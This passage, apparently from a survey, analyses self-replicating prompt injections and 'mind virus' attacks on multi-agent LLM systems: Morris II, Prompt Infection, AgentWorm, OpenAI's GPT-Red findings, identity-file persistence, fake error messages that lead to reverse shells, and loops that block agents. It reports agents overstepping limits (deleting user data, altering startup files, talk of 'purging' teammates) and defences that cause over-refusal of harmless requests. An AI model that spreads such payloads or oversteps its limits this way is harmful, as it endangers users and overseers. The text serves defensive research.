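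The model chose recipients from the user's recent correspondents, and the client forwarded the advertisement to them with the picture attached. The model gave only a short answer, and the client made an exact copy of the image.

This is easier to do with an image than the attack in *Agent Smith*, where the image had to work in hundreds of different conversations. The client requests the classification before it gives the model any of the user's other mail, so the model processes almost the same input for every recipient. However, Cohen and colleagues assumed that a "forward" answer guaranteed the spread and didn't measure a propagation rate. The attacker also needs the model's weights or an image that transfers from another model.

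The researchers perturbed ten pictures to make the model write target texts of one to 64 tokens, and found that success fell as the target grew longer. This limit hardly matters for an image that only has to trigger a forwarding rule, because the model then needs to write very little. It would matter more if the model had to write a whole set of instructions for the next agent.

### Prompt Infection in a chain of agents

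Morris II spreads between different people's assistants, while the planted text in *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) spreads between the agents of one system. The text has four parts: an opening that makes an agent drop its assignment, a list of tasks for agents in different roles, a note where each agent can add data, and an instruction to pass everything on.

That structure lets the attacker combine the abilities of several agents. In the data theft test, the first agent reads a planted document and passes the text on. An agent with database access adds customer records to the text, and an agent that can run code sends it all to the attacker. At the purchasing desk, the web reader, bookkeeper and mailer could carry out those steps.

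Lee and Tiwari tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 user requests involving emails, PDFs and web pages. They paired each request with three kinds of planted text, for scams, manipulated content and links to malware. For comparison, they used text without the instruction to copy itself, which could make the first agent pass a command to the second but could not spread further.

When all the agents shared the full message history, the self-copying text succeeded about 14 percent more often than the simple version on GPT-4o, and about three times as often on GPT-3.5. The exception was data theft with more than three agents, where the simple version did slightly better, probably because copying a long text while also handling data gave each agent more chances to make mistakes.

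The instruction to copy the text mattered most when each agent received only part of the history from the agents before it. Text without this instruction rarely got past the second agent. Success rates for the self-copying text were about 20 percent lower than when agents received the full history, because one agent that failed to copy it ended the attack. For example, if each of five agents copied the text 90 percent of the time, it would get through all five in 59 percent of runs ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$).

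GPT-4o was more vulnerable overall than the older GPT-3.5, because it copied the text accurately and carried out the tasks properly. Lee and Tiwari also write that GPT-4o ignored 66 percent of self-copying attacks, compared with 9 percent for GPT-3.5. These figures come from a breakdown of why attacks failed, so they are probably shares of the failed attacks only, which is consistent with GPT-4o being more vulnerable overall. Most of GPT-3.5's failures came from carrying out the attack incorrectly.

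### Getting into memory

Lee and Tiwari also tested the text in a simulated town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that chatted in random pairs. They started by overwriting one agent's system prompt, so the test measured how the text spreads, not how an attacker would infect the first agent. The text reached all 10 agents after an average of 4.7 turns and all 50 after about 10.7. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number infected can at most double each turn, so full infection takes at least four turns for 10 agents and six for 50.

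They call the spread more efficient in larger towns because the number of turns grew more slowly than the population, but the infection equation predicts that pattern for any outbreak of this kind.

Each agent retrieved only three memories at a time, based on how recent, relevant and important they were. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the infectious text an average rating of 1.94, which rose to 10 when the researchers added a sentence asking for the highest rating.

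The infection died out after three turns without that sentence. When the sentence was included, agents kept retrieving the text into their contexts, and each retrieval also made it count as recent. Like the image in *Agent Smith*, the text had to be retrieved ahead of other entries, but here the attacker could ask the model that scored the text to give it a high score.

### Labels on messages

As a defence, Lee and Tiwari proposed putting the sending agent's name in front of every message so that the next model can tell it from a user's request. By itself, this lowered the attack success rate by only 5 percent. It brought the rate down to 3 percent when combined with an instruction never to alter the user's request, and it stopped every attack when combined with marking, which puts a special symbol into agents' messages to set them apart from the user's.

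The last result calls for some caution because marking alone also stopped every attack at first. When the researchers rewrote the text to get around the symbol, the attack succeeded 76 percent of the time. They wrote all their attacks by hand and acknowledge that automated methods can get past defences of this kind.

The success rates for Morris II and Prompt Infection are out of date, since the commercial models tested were all from 2023 and 2024. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reran Morris II on Falcon3, an open model from December 2024, but that model is also nearly two years old.

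### Worms that live in configuration files

Newer worms don't need a retrieval module to find them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of attacks that use planted prompts as malware, separates attacks that persist only through retrieval from those that persist without it. Morris II is in the first group because it stays inactive in the archive until a similar email arrives. ZombieAgent, a January 2026 attack on ChatGPT, copies itself and persists without retrieval.

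*AgentWorm* (2026), first released under the name ClawWorm, applied this to OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw agents run for long periods, use tools and exchange messages across several platforms. The attack begins with a single message and then runs by itself:

1. The message gets the agent to change its core configuration, which the software loads at every start.
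2. After each restart, the agent runs the attacker's payload.
3. When the agent meets another agent, it passes the worm on.

In *Mind Viruses*, the worm can travel in chat messages or in malicious skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent. An agent that follows the contaminated installation instructions infects its own context and files. Malicious commands are easy to hide there because legitimate installation instructions also tell agents to run commands and change settings. A filter that blocked every document containing such instructions would also block ordinary software manuals.

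An installer can also copy the instructions, so the model doesn't have to. *Mind Viruses* tested an install script altered to overwrite the file that held the agent's standing instructions. The agent was infected once it ran the script, even if the model would have refused to write the same text into that file itself.

*AgentWorm* tested five underlying models, three routes of infection and three payloads on a closed test system. The attack also worked on a different platform, Hermes Agent, and the paper concludes that the weakness lies in the design these agents share. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) went further with a worm that spread between different agent platforms through saved files, in chains of three transmissions. The worm's text also had to survive summarising and paraphrasing, which would help it at the purchasing desk, where the orchestrator rewrites requests before passing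 them on.

### OpenAI's disclosure of September 2026

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, had found injections that made an agent do a harmful task and also copy the injection into its output. The finding dates from 27 June. Cross describes these cases:

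- **Email.** A user asked an agent to answer an email. A hidden instruction made it append the entire original message to its reply, so the injection went to the recipient.
- **Files.** A fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In another case, an agent removed a security scan from a build script, the file that controls how a program is assembled.
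- **Slack.** A chain of messages in the workplace chat program led an agent through several steps, after which it sent messages and reposted the injection.

The build script attack used a fake note about compaction. When an agent's context is nearly full, its software compacts the history by replacing it with a summary, so a convincing fake can pass for the agent's own record of what it was doing. Real summaries can also contain injections. Willison (2026) discusses another OpenAI report, in which models in training wrote injections into their own compaction summaries, so the text passed into the same model's later context without a second agent.

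The email and file cases used internal research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack case used GPT-5.5. All tool calls were simulated, and OpenAI observed no effects outside the simulation. In each published example, one agent reproduced the injection. OpenAI didn't show a second agent obeying the copy, so the examples cover steps 1 to 3 of the cycle but not step 4.

The basic idea has been public since 2023, and Morris II and Prompt Infection had already shown text passing between agents. Cross nonetheless says OpenAI published its finding because the type of attack is new. The finding adds evidence that much more recent models can still be made to copy an injection, and that an automated attacker can find the wording without a person designing it.

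The email case is also harder to detect than Morris II because replies often include the original message. A Morris II reply looks suspicious because it ends with unexplained instructions and a list of phone numbers. A monitor that flagged every repeated message would flag a large share of ordinary correspondence.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to build an attacker against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, as described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The attacker sent each candidate injection to a simulator, which, according to CyberScoop, played out how the agent would behave if it encountered the text.

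OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a larger system that uses self-play, in which an attacker and a varied group of defending models train together:

1. Each training environment specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. It also specifies what counts as a successful attack.
2. GPT-Red writes an injection, observes the response and tries again.
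3. It earns a reward if the defender fails in the specified way. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.
4. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks to keep earning rewards.

The requirement to finish the task matters because a defender rewarded only for resisting could get a perfect score by refusing to process any email. OpenAI reports that its normal capability tests and its tests for excessive refusal showed no such side effect.

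GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios unlike those it had trained on, while human testers found one in 13 percent. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts each side made, so the gap may partly come from GPT-Red trying more times. Even so, testing by people alone would have missed most of the scenarios in which the model could fail.

The attacker also succeeded outside its training environments. OpenAI let it practise on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in the company's office, then used the resulting attacks on the real machine. The attacks got the vending agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over 100 dollars and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

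### What the defending models learned

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a class of direct injection that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which presumably imitates the model's own reasoning. These attacks worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

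The 0.05 percent is an average over attempts, so it can't be compared with the 84 percent, which is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. Some types of attack can also succeed more often than the average. OpenAI gives only an upper bound of 10 percent for Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks, so their success rate could be far above 0.05 percent.

Direct injections also do not cover the email and file cases, where the attack arrives in third-party content. OpenAI reports over 97 percent accuracy against attacks of this kind on several tests involving browsing and developer tools, which could still mean failures in up to 3 percent of cases.

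Results with other attackers are a better guide to how far the training carries over. In the Gray Swan test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts. A failure rate of 0.05 percent on each independent attempt would give only about 0.75 percent over 15 attempts. Part of the difference comes from the type of injection. GPT-5.6 Sol had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks before being tested against GPT-Red, and it had less practice with the attacks that people wrote for Gray Swan.

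We can infer little about GPT-5.6 Sol or Astra from the self-copying cases, which involved older models. GPT-Red could already break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5, so it isn't surprising that it could make GPT-5.5 repeat an injection. We still lack the same test on the newer models.

### What this training leaves uncovered

GPT-Red looks for the failures it is rewarded for finding. The Hacker News (2026) lists sample goals from GPT-Red's tests, including stealing passwords, disabling two-factor authentication and sending fraudulent payment instructions. None of the listed goals involves spreading to another agent. According to Cross, OpenAI has since made self-reproduction an explicit goal in GPT-Red's training. This should help with copies that the model makes, but it won't help when a mail program quotes the original message or a script overwrites a configuration file.

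Images are a larger gap for multimodal agents. OpenAI's account of GPT-Red doesn't mention perturbed images, and the image version of Morris II, like Wu's altered photographs, contains no instruction that a model could refuse. GPT-Red at least partly covers attacks that unfold over several messages, since it found the Slack case, but OpenAI gives no success rate for them. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red.

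OpenAI itself doesn't expect training to stop every attack. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports the company's view that injection attacks on AI browsers may never be fully solved. Cross suggests controls outside the model, including having a person approve bulk messages and setting strict formats for what one agent can pass to another. Approval would have stopped the 2023 email to all contacts, but not Morris II, which travels in single replies. A strict format would help more at the purchasing desk, because a web reader that could return only a supplier number, a price and a date would have nowhere to put a copied instruction.

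Strict formats are much harder to impose on email between companies, where people need to write freely. A worm there would also reach assistants from many developers, while OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and uses it to train its own models. One resistant model protects its users and slows the spread, but whether the worm dies out depends on how many of the people they email use less resistant models.

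## Goals that spread by persuasion in agent teams

The worms described so far spread only if an exact or near-exact copy of some text reaches the next agent. A goal can survive rewording, so agents can also spread one by arguing for it in ordinary messages. Papadopoulos, Shah, Zimmerman and Lindsey studied this in *Mind Viruses* (August 2026). They define a mind virus as any idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to pass it on. An agent adopts a goal when its messages, files and actions start to promote it. All the payloads are text, though several of the models tested, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, also read images.

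### One infected agent in a coding team

The first experiment used teams of six agents, each running for 30 turns. Five took coding tasks from a queue, worked in a shared folder and could message one another. The sixth was given the goal in its instructions and told to spread it, and could only send direct messages.

The researchers compared two topologies. In the fully connected one, the infected agent could message all five teammates. In the other, it could message only one teammate, which could then message the rest, so the goal took two hops to reach most of the team.

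Two of the goals were mild ones, devotion to whales and advocacy for the welfare of AI systems. The harmful ones were AI dominance over humans ("AI supremacy") and the dominance of one country, for which the researchers averaged results for China, America and Germany. To find wording that spreads, they had another model, Kimi K2.5, write variations on a payload, tried each on a few teams, kept the best and repeated the process. They used Kimi because Claude models refused to write such text.

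Each of the five clean agents kept a private memory file. At the end of a run, the agents received a notice that their contexts were about to be erased and had one last turn to write down what mattered. A judge model then scored each file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as an infection. An agent that retold a story about whales got a 1. To get a 3, it had to write its own arguments or plans for protecting them. The researchers had tried scoring the whole conversation, but agents sometimes went along with the goal in messages without adopting it.

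The clean agents had instructions to record teammates' ideas, which may have raised the scores. A file could mention the goal just because the agent followed those instructions. The strict threshold should exclude most such cases.

### Harmful goals met more resistance

The goal of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The mild goals spread much more widely. DeepSeek was an exception for the AI welfare goal because it didn't write the goal to its memory file. The researchers attributed this failure mainly to the model's limited ability.

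The researchers evolved the harmful payloads only on Gemini 3 Flash, after every attempt on Haiku had failed, so the six models didn't face equally well-prepared attacks. GPT-5.4 resisted wording tuned for a different model, which is weaker evidence of robustness than Haiku's resistance to wording tuned for Haiku.

Few agents became infected when the goal needed two hops, because it usually stopped at the first teammate. Here too, the researchers had evolved the payloads in a different setting, on fully connected teams. Hagag and colleagues give another reason not to draw strong conclusions from a comparison of two topologies. Across six models, they found that the topology that was safest in one environment was the riskiest in another.

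Infection could change what a team did. In one run, Haiku agents with the whale goal wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact researchers, but couldn't because they had no email. In a Gemini team with the AI supremacy goal, agents dropped their tasks and altered a startup file so that their slogans would persist. One also sent a command to the cloud service that hosted the sandbox (the isolated computer they worked on), which happened in only one of 20 runs. Agents much more often discussed converting or "purging" teammates that had not joined them, including in conversations between two agents that had both started out uninfected.

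### Meetings between strangers

In a team, the infected agent can keep messaging the same teammates until they give in. The researchers built a second experiment to see whether a goal could travel through a large network whose members meet only briefly. They modelled its agents on OpenClaw, the platform that AgentWorm attacked:

1. Two agents, each on its own isolated computer, start up connected to each other. One has infected files and the other has clean ones.
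2. Each gets ten turns to send messages and change its own files.
3. A judge model checks whether the clean agent's files now contain the payload and would probably make it spread the payload further.
4. The software erases the conversation. If the judge found an infection, the new carrier goes on to meet other clean agents, with only its files to guide it.

The two most important files are SOUL.md and MEMORY.md. SOUL.md, the identity file, describes the agent's character and purpose, and the software puts its contents into the system prompt at every start. MEMORY.md holds notes, but the agent has to open the file to read them.

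The number of carriers could grow too fast to simulate, so the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each step and divided them among the current carriers. If a share $p$ of these meetings leads to infection, an outbreak grows when each carrier meets more than $1/p$ clean agents.

Ideologies were hard to keep intact over many steps. Some payloads kept infecting agents at a steady rate while their meaning drifted. A message about AI rights became a general promise to treat other agents as real, and one about American dominance became a remark that agents depend on Linux servers. Each agent reworded what it received, and the goal also blended with the helpful character in the default identity file.

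The researchers then evolved new payloads in the chain, scoring them on two-step runs. Some kept most of their meaning over ten steps, often because they instructed each agent to copy at least part of the text word for word. Agents accepted the text because it was persuasive, but exact copying kept it stable, so the most durable ideologies closely resembled the worms that spread through email and files.

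### Four payloads that make agents act

The researchers also evolved payloads that spread an action instead of a belief:

- Create a text file that advertises a cryptocurrency.
- Alter the version-control program git so that it silently adds a marker to the user's files.
- Delete files from the user's home directory.
- Download and run an installation script from an unknown source.

All four payloads spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They made the action seem useful or harmless. The deletion payload, for example, described the files as rubbish left by a previous user. In one run, a Haiku agent deleted its user's research notes, passwords and access keys, although its identity file told it to treat the user's data with respect. Whether a payload spread depended more on its excuse than on the harm involved, but an excuse wasn't always enough. No payload for stealing secrets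 spread on Haiku, despite several attempts to evolve one.

The table shows what happened when carriers met clean agents. A carrier failed if, for example, it never mentioned the payload, and a clean agent failed if it refused.

| Where the spreader carried the payload | Share of attempts | Succeeded | Spreader failed | Recipient failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md of the first agent, planted by the researchers | n/a | 61% | 1% | 38% |
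| SOUL.md of a later agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files only | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

After the first step, about half of all attempts succeeded ($0.88 \times 0.55 + 0.12 \times 0.17 \approx 0.50$), so an outbreak under these conditions would grow if each carrier met more than two clean agents. About 96 percent of the successful attempts came from agents with the payload in SOUL.md.

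Other files did badly mainly because the agent often missed or ignored the payload after a restart. In attempts where the spreader acted on the payload, the success rates were closer, at about 71 percent for SOUL.md and 55 percent for other files.

Preventing agents from editing their own identity files might protect them less than the 96 percent figure suggests, because these payloads included explicit instructions to write to SOUL.md, and an attacker could evolve others that don't. Haiku was often reluctant to change SOUL.md for an ideology, and the AI welfare payload spread just as well through ordinary files.

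### Twenty steps

In a longer test, the researchers ran each action payload for 20 steps and erased everything except SOUL.md between meetings. All four payloads were still spreading at the end. Xakep, a Russian security magazine, overstates the reliability of the spread by describing this as 20 consecutive transfers from one agent to another.

Each step consisted of 20 meetings, and one success was enough to continue. If each meeting has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all 20 fail is about one in a million. At that rate, a single chain of agents with one meeting per step would also have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through all 20 steps. The test therefore shows that the payloads remained infectious, though most single chains would have broken early.

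Agents changed some payloads as they passed them on, softening commands, crediting a named agent with introducing the text, or adding a list of the agents that had carried it. The researchers tested the surviving versions in 50 new meetings each and found some that infected more agents than the originals. With samples this small, a gap of less than about 20 percentage points could be due to chance, so this is only suggestive evidence that payloads improve as they spread.

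### Models, idle agents and odd language

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain as well. Even when the researchers put the payload in its identity file, the model removed the text and warned the other agent. They couldn't evolve even a harmless action that would spread on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its identity file was empty.

A model's resistance to one kind of payload does not reliably predict its resistance to another. GPT-5.4 and Haiku both resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, but GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as Haiku to the action payloads. A call for machines to rule over humans is easy to recognise as harmful, whereas a request to restore a missing tool looks like routine maintenance.

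Agents with an empty identity file were the easiest to infect. Giving them coding tasks reduced the spread, mostly because carriers worked on old project files and never mentioned the payload. This protection could be unreliable in teams that need to message each other often. A detailed personality didn't protect agents from the action payloads, and an agent playing a pirate accepted the installation script in character. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them more suspicious of messages and lowered infection rates considerably.

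Many payloads also share a peculiar style, with talk of resonance, consciousness and networks of "nodes". This style comes largely from the models that write the payloads, since it was about as common in freshly generated payloads as in those that had survived selection. For example, 86 percent of the fresh payloads and 79 percent of the surviving ones used the language of nodes.

Removing the mystical style weakened the harmful ideologies on average but made little difference to most of the action payloads. The researchers isolated a pattern of internal activity associated with the style in two open models, Gemma and Qwen. Strengthening that pattern made the models contact other agents more often, although the pattern may also have been associated with stronger appeals to spread a belief. A filter for mystical language would catch many of these payloads, but an attacker could rewrite them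 in plain words.

### A warning in one paragraph

The most effective defence was a short paragraph at the end of the identity file, warning the agent that some agents carry self-spreading ideas and instructing it to refuse any request to both do something and pass the request on. The researchers used the first version a model generated, and it stopped the action payloads completely in the main tests. In many cases, the warned agent also got the infected agent to remove the payload from its own identity file.

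They then tried to evolve payloads that would get past the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model writing the variations received full transcripts of the failures. After 15 generations and more than 150 payloads, none had spread beyond one hop. The best used much subtler language and infected the next agent about 5 percent of the time.

The warning describes clear requests to pass a payload on. These payloads can hardly do without such a request, because agents soon stop passing on a payload that doesn't clearly ask them to. Like training against injections, the warning doesn't help when software copies the payload.

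A more capable attacker might also do better. Even without the warning, Kimi failed to find a deletion payload that spread on Haiku, and the researchers got one only by having Claude revise a payload repeatedly. They appear to have used the weaker method when testing the warning, and they didn't try established jailbreaks, which might make a model disregard its system prompt altogether.

### What warnings cost in cooperation

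*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such warnings protect a team and how much they reduce cooperation. The researchers simulated a laboratory with seven agents and sent one of them a malicious message meant to make the laboratory's robot destroy equipment. The agents usually spread the instruction in their own words, as the coding agents did with their goals.

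The defenders tried two protections. One was a general safety instruction in the system prompt. The other, which they call a vaccine, gave the agent a false memory of having safely handled an unrelated malicious request, such as an order to send the laboratory's microscope to a stranger. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop the spread.

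Peigné and colleagues measured cooperation by giving six unusual but harmless instructions to 30 agents with realistic message histories. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

| Defence | Runs in which the attack failed | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
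| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made agents safer but also made them refuse many harmless requests. With the active instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o accepted 16.7 percent of harmless requests, down from 91.7 percent. The vaccines did not measurably reduce cooperation. The active vaccine's lead over the instructions in the middle column is only four or five runs out of 180 and could easily be due to chance, so the real advantage of vaccines is that agents keep cooperating with harmless requests.

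The averages also hide differences between models. Both instructions seemed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, and the passive vaccine had no effect on GPT-4o mini.

Two of the four defences in this experiment did not make collaboration worse. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) therefore reads the experiment too generally when it defines the "multi-agent security tax" as an observed trade-off in which stronger controls reduce harm but also worsen collaboration. The experiment also measures cooperation indirectly, by whether agents accept odd requests. Accepting them isn't the same as finishing a project, and refusing one from a teammate may sometimes be sensible.

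The warning in *Mind Viruses* is narrower than a general instruction to beware of suspicious messages, so it may be less disruptive. But its wording also covers legitimate requests. If the orchestrator at the purchasing desk told the analyst to use a new supplier code and pass it on to the bookkeeper, a warned analyst could refuse. *Mind Viruses* doesn't measure how the warning affects ordinary work. Apparently no one has tested a vaccine against payloads evolved to defeat it. That test would be worth doing because a vaccine might provide similar protection without the refusals.

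### How limited the risk is

The researchers conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat. Their tests on a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, support the "limited" part. Payloads had to spread through public posts, and none that relied on agents to copy the text got past the first agent, even when the agents had empty identity files. Infected agents wrote diluted versions of the original post, which had to compete with everything else on the site. The installation script that overwrites an identity file did better, succeeding over one hop about 60 percent of the time on Gemini 3 Flash but only about 5 percent on GPT-5.4.

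They also searched an archive of 1.4 million posts from the real Moltbook, up to 18 March 2026. They found about 2,000 apparent attempts to start a mind virus, by about 400 accounts, but no clear case of one agent infecting a second that then infected a third. A few accounts usually wrote most of the posts, and activity faded when those accounts stopped. The search began with keywords for explicit attempts, so it could have missed a goal that spread in subtler language.

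They also argue that an attacker often doesn't need self-spreading text. On a social network, an attacker can just flood the site with posts. In a coding team, one compromised agent may already give the attacker access to the machine that all the agents share.

This last argument is weaker when agents have separate permissions. At the purchasing desk, for example, an attacker has to get from the web reader to the mailer. The researchers expect such cases to become more common as companies use more specialised agents.

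In the closest evidence on this case, few agents became infected in a coding team where the goal needed two hops. But those payloads had evolved in teams that required only one hop. In the chain, evolving payloads over two hops produced some that lasted for ten hops, so the low infection rate in the team may be due more to the payloads than to the layout. Repeating the team experiment with payloads evolved for two hops would test this.

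An established outbreak would also be hard to clean up. If an operator resets agents one at a time, the remaining carriers can reinfect them. The operator would have to reset all the agents at once, or add the warning to each agent's identity file before reconnecting it.

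## Altered messages, blocked agents and misplaced trust

An attacker who uses a mind virus has to persuade every agent it reaches. Attackers can avoid much of that work by targeting the messages agents exchange, the reports they act on and the tools they share. Most experiments with these attacks use text, but multimodal agents also depend on messages, reports and shared tools.

### Rewriting one agent's messages

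He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, tested an attacker who controls only the messages going to one agent. He knows the group's task, but not which models the agents run on or how they are connected, and he can't change any agent, tool or other message. He uses a language model of his own, which works in a loop:

1. It intercepts the messages that other agents have sent to the victim.
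2. It judges from them how far its previous instruction has moved the group towards the attacker's goal.
3. It writes a new instruction that fits the victim's role and sends it to the victim.
4. The victim replies to the other agents as usual.

From the fourth step on, nothing is forged. The other agents receive a genuine message from a genuine colleague.

The researchers built groups of three to six GPT-4o agents with AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks for connecting agents. One goal was to shift the group's answer to a multiple-choice question by four letters, so that B became F. In programming tasks, the attacker tried to add a function that scans the names of the user's files. Another goal was to make the group refuse to help at all. The table shows success rates with AutoGen.

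| Attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | Fully connected | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter, biology questions | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Extra function, programming problems | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Refusal, biology questions | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |
| Refusal, programming problems | 86.5% | 83.9% | 87.3% | 84.9% |

Agents that discuss an answer can object to an absurd one, such as F, but they have less reason to object to an extra function, because the program still works. He and colleagues conclude that refusal is the easier goal, but that holds only for the multiple-choice questions. On programming problems, attacks aimed at adding an extra function succeeded more often than those aimed at refusal in 15 of 16 comparisons.

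The victim's position may explain much of why the chain looks weaker than the other topologies. In the fully connected group, the agents spoke in a fixed order before a judge model decided. Targeting the last of the three speakers instead of the second raised the attacker's success rate with wrong letters from 43.9 to 95.3 percent, slightly above the chain's rate. In the tree, targeting a higher agent instead of a lower one raised it from 40.7 to 67.4 percent.

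Persuasive wording also strengthens the attack here. In the fully connected group, the attacker's least persuasive prompt produced wrong letters in 13.6 percent of cases, compared with 43.9 percent for the prompt with the strongest claims of expertise and the firmest demands.

The researchers also attacked MetaGPT and ChatDev, two systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. MetaGPT's agents work in a chain with no step for checking or correction, and the attack succeeded 76 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the victim and the task. In ChatDev, the attack succeeded 45 to 69 percent of the time through the chief technology officer or the programmer, but never through the chief executive or the chief product officer. He and colleagues attribute the failures to ChatDev's fixed goal and output for each phase of work. The chief executive and chief product officer also take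 no part in the coding phase, so they had little opportunity to insert code.

None of these tests included breaking into a real connection. Agents inside one program often exchange messages without a network, so an attacker would need access to the machine. The attack is more plausible when agents run on different companies' servers, but ordinary encryption and authentication should stop an attacker who controls only the network between them.

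### Stopping the work

An attacker who only wants to stop the group can use a simpler message. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) planted an instruction that makes an agent repeat it as its reply. The reply goes to the agent's neighbours and also back to the agent as its next input, which keeps it busy. The task stalls while the operator pays for useless replies. Unlike the self-copying text in *Prompt Infection*, this instruction contains no other task.

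If $P$ is the planted text, $R$ the reply that repeats it, $t_m$ the time of the attack and $\mathcal{R}(a_b)$ the set of agents that messages from the first victim $a_b$ can reach, the attack aims for

$$\forall a \in \mathcal{R}(a_b)\ \ \exists d \ge 0:\quad a^{t_m+d}(P) = R \Leftrightarrow P.$$

If the attack works perfectly, every agent within reach eventually gets stuck, but real models sometimes fail to repeat the text.

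Zhou and colleagues tested four commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and started each run at a random agent. They compared the self-repeating text with a plain instruction to repeat the last action 100 times and tell the other agents to do the same. When every agent could broadcast to all the others, the plain instruction blocked more agents than the self-repeating text in 8 of 24 settings, including all six with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The self-repeating text had less of an advantage here because it did not need to travel far.

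It did much better when agents could message only some of the others. Averaged over the four models, it blocked about 95 percent of agents in a star, 83 percent in a chain and 80 percent in a tree. The plain instruction blocked 75, 44 and 45 percent, respectively. Blocking also peaked fastest in the star, in about four turns, probably because the central agent is connected to all the others.

The researchers tried to detect the attack by having GPT-4o rate how dangerous messages were. As a monitor inside the group, it intercepted less than a quarter of the attacks. They also measured how unusual the wording was, but the attack messages were almost as ordinary as normal ones.

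Both checks are poorly suited to this attack, because an instruction to repeat something doesn't have to be violent, obscene or oddly worded. The repetition should be much easier to detect. Ordinary software could count near-identical messages and cut off an agent that exceeds a limit, without judging what the messages mean. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

### One faulty member

An attacker may instead control an agent and use it to feed the group wrong answers. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compared how much accuracy different arrangements of agents lose when this happens. It introduced the errors either by rewriting an agent's profile so that it would make mistakes or by inserting them directly into its messages.

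Accuracy fell by 5.51 points in hierarchical groups, 10.54 in flat groups (where agents talk as equals) and 23.72 in linear groups (which resemble He's chain). The researchers attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical groups to a higher-level agent that receives several answers to the same question and can compare them.

On GPT-3.5, agents with rewritten profiles did slightly less damage than inserted errors (a drop of 11.42 against 12.12), because they gradually lost track of their assignment and started following other agents' requests to correct mistakes. On GPT-4o, the rewritten profiles did more damage. Stronger models may therefore be better at following instructions to cause harm, just as GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at carrying out the instructions in *Prompt Infection*.

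A hierarchy protects a group only if it also provides a second opinion. In Hagag and colleagues' star-shaped system, each specialist received a different part of the task, and the system completed more harmful browser tasks than a single agent. The purchasing desk has the same weakness because only the web reader opens the supplier's page, so the orchestrator can't check the reader's report against another account. A second web reader running on a different model could provide that account.

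### A false error message

Agents in a group also have to report problems to one another. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed how an attacker can use such a report to make an orchestrator run a malicious program. They call this control-flow hijacking because the attack changes which agent acts next and what that agent does.

The simplest version needs one malicious file, such as a saved email attachment:

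1. The user asks the system to show what is in the file, and the orchestrator gives the job to a file-reading agent.
2. The file contains program code and text that imitates an error message, claiming that nobody can view the file without running it. The file reader returns this text as its result.
3. The orchestrator treats the text as a status report from its own agent. Since it is supposed to find ways around failures, it changes the plan and tells the code-running agent to run the file.
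4. The code-running agent does so, and the program opens a reverse shell, a connection that gives the attacker a command line on the user's computer.

The attacker's text starts as data, the file content that the user wanted to see. At the second hand-over, when the file reader returns it, the text becomes metadata, the information about progress and errors that the orchestrator uses to decide what happens next. Security researchers call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy.

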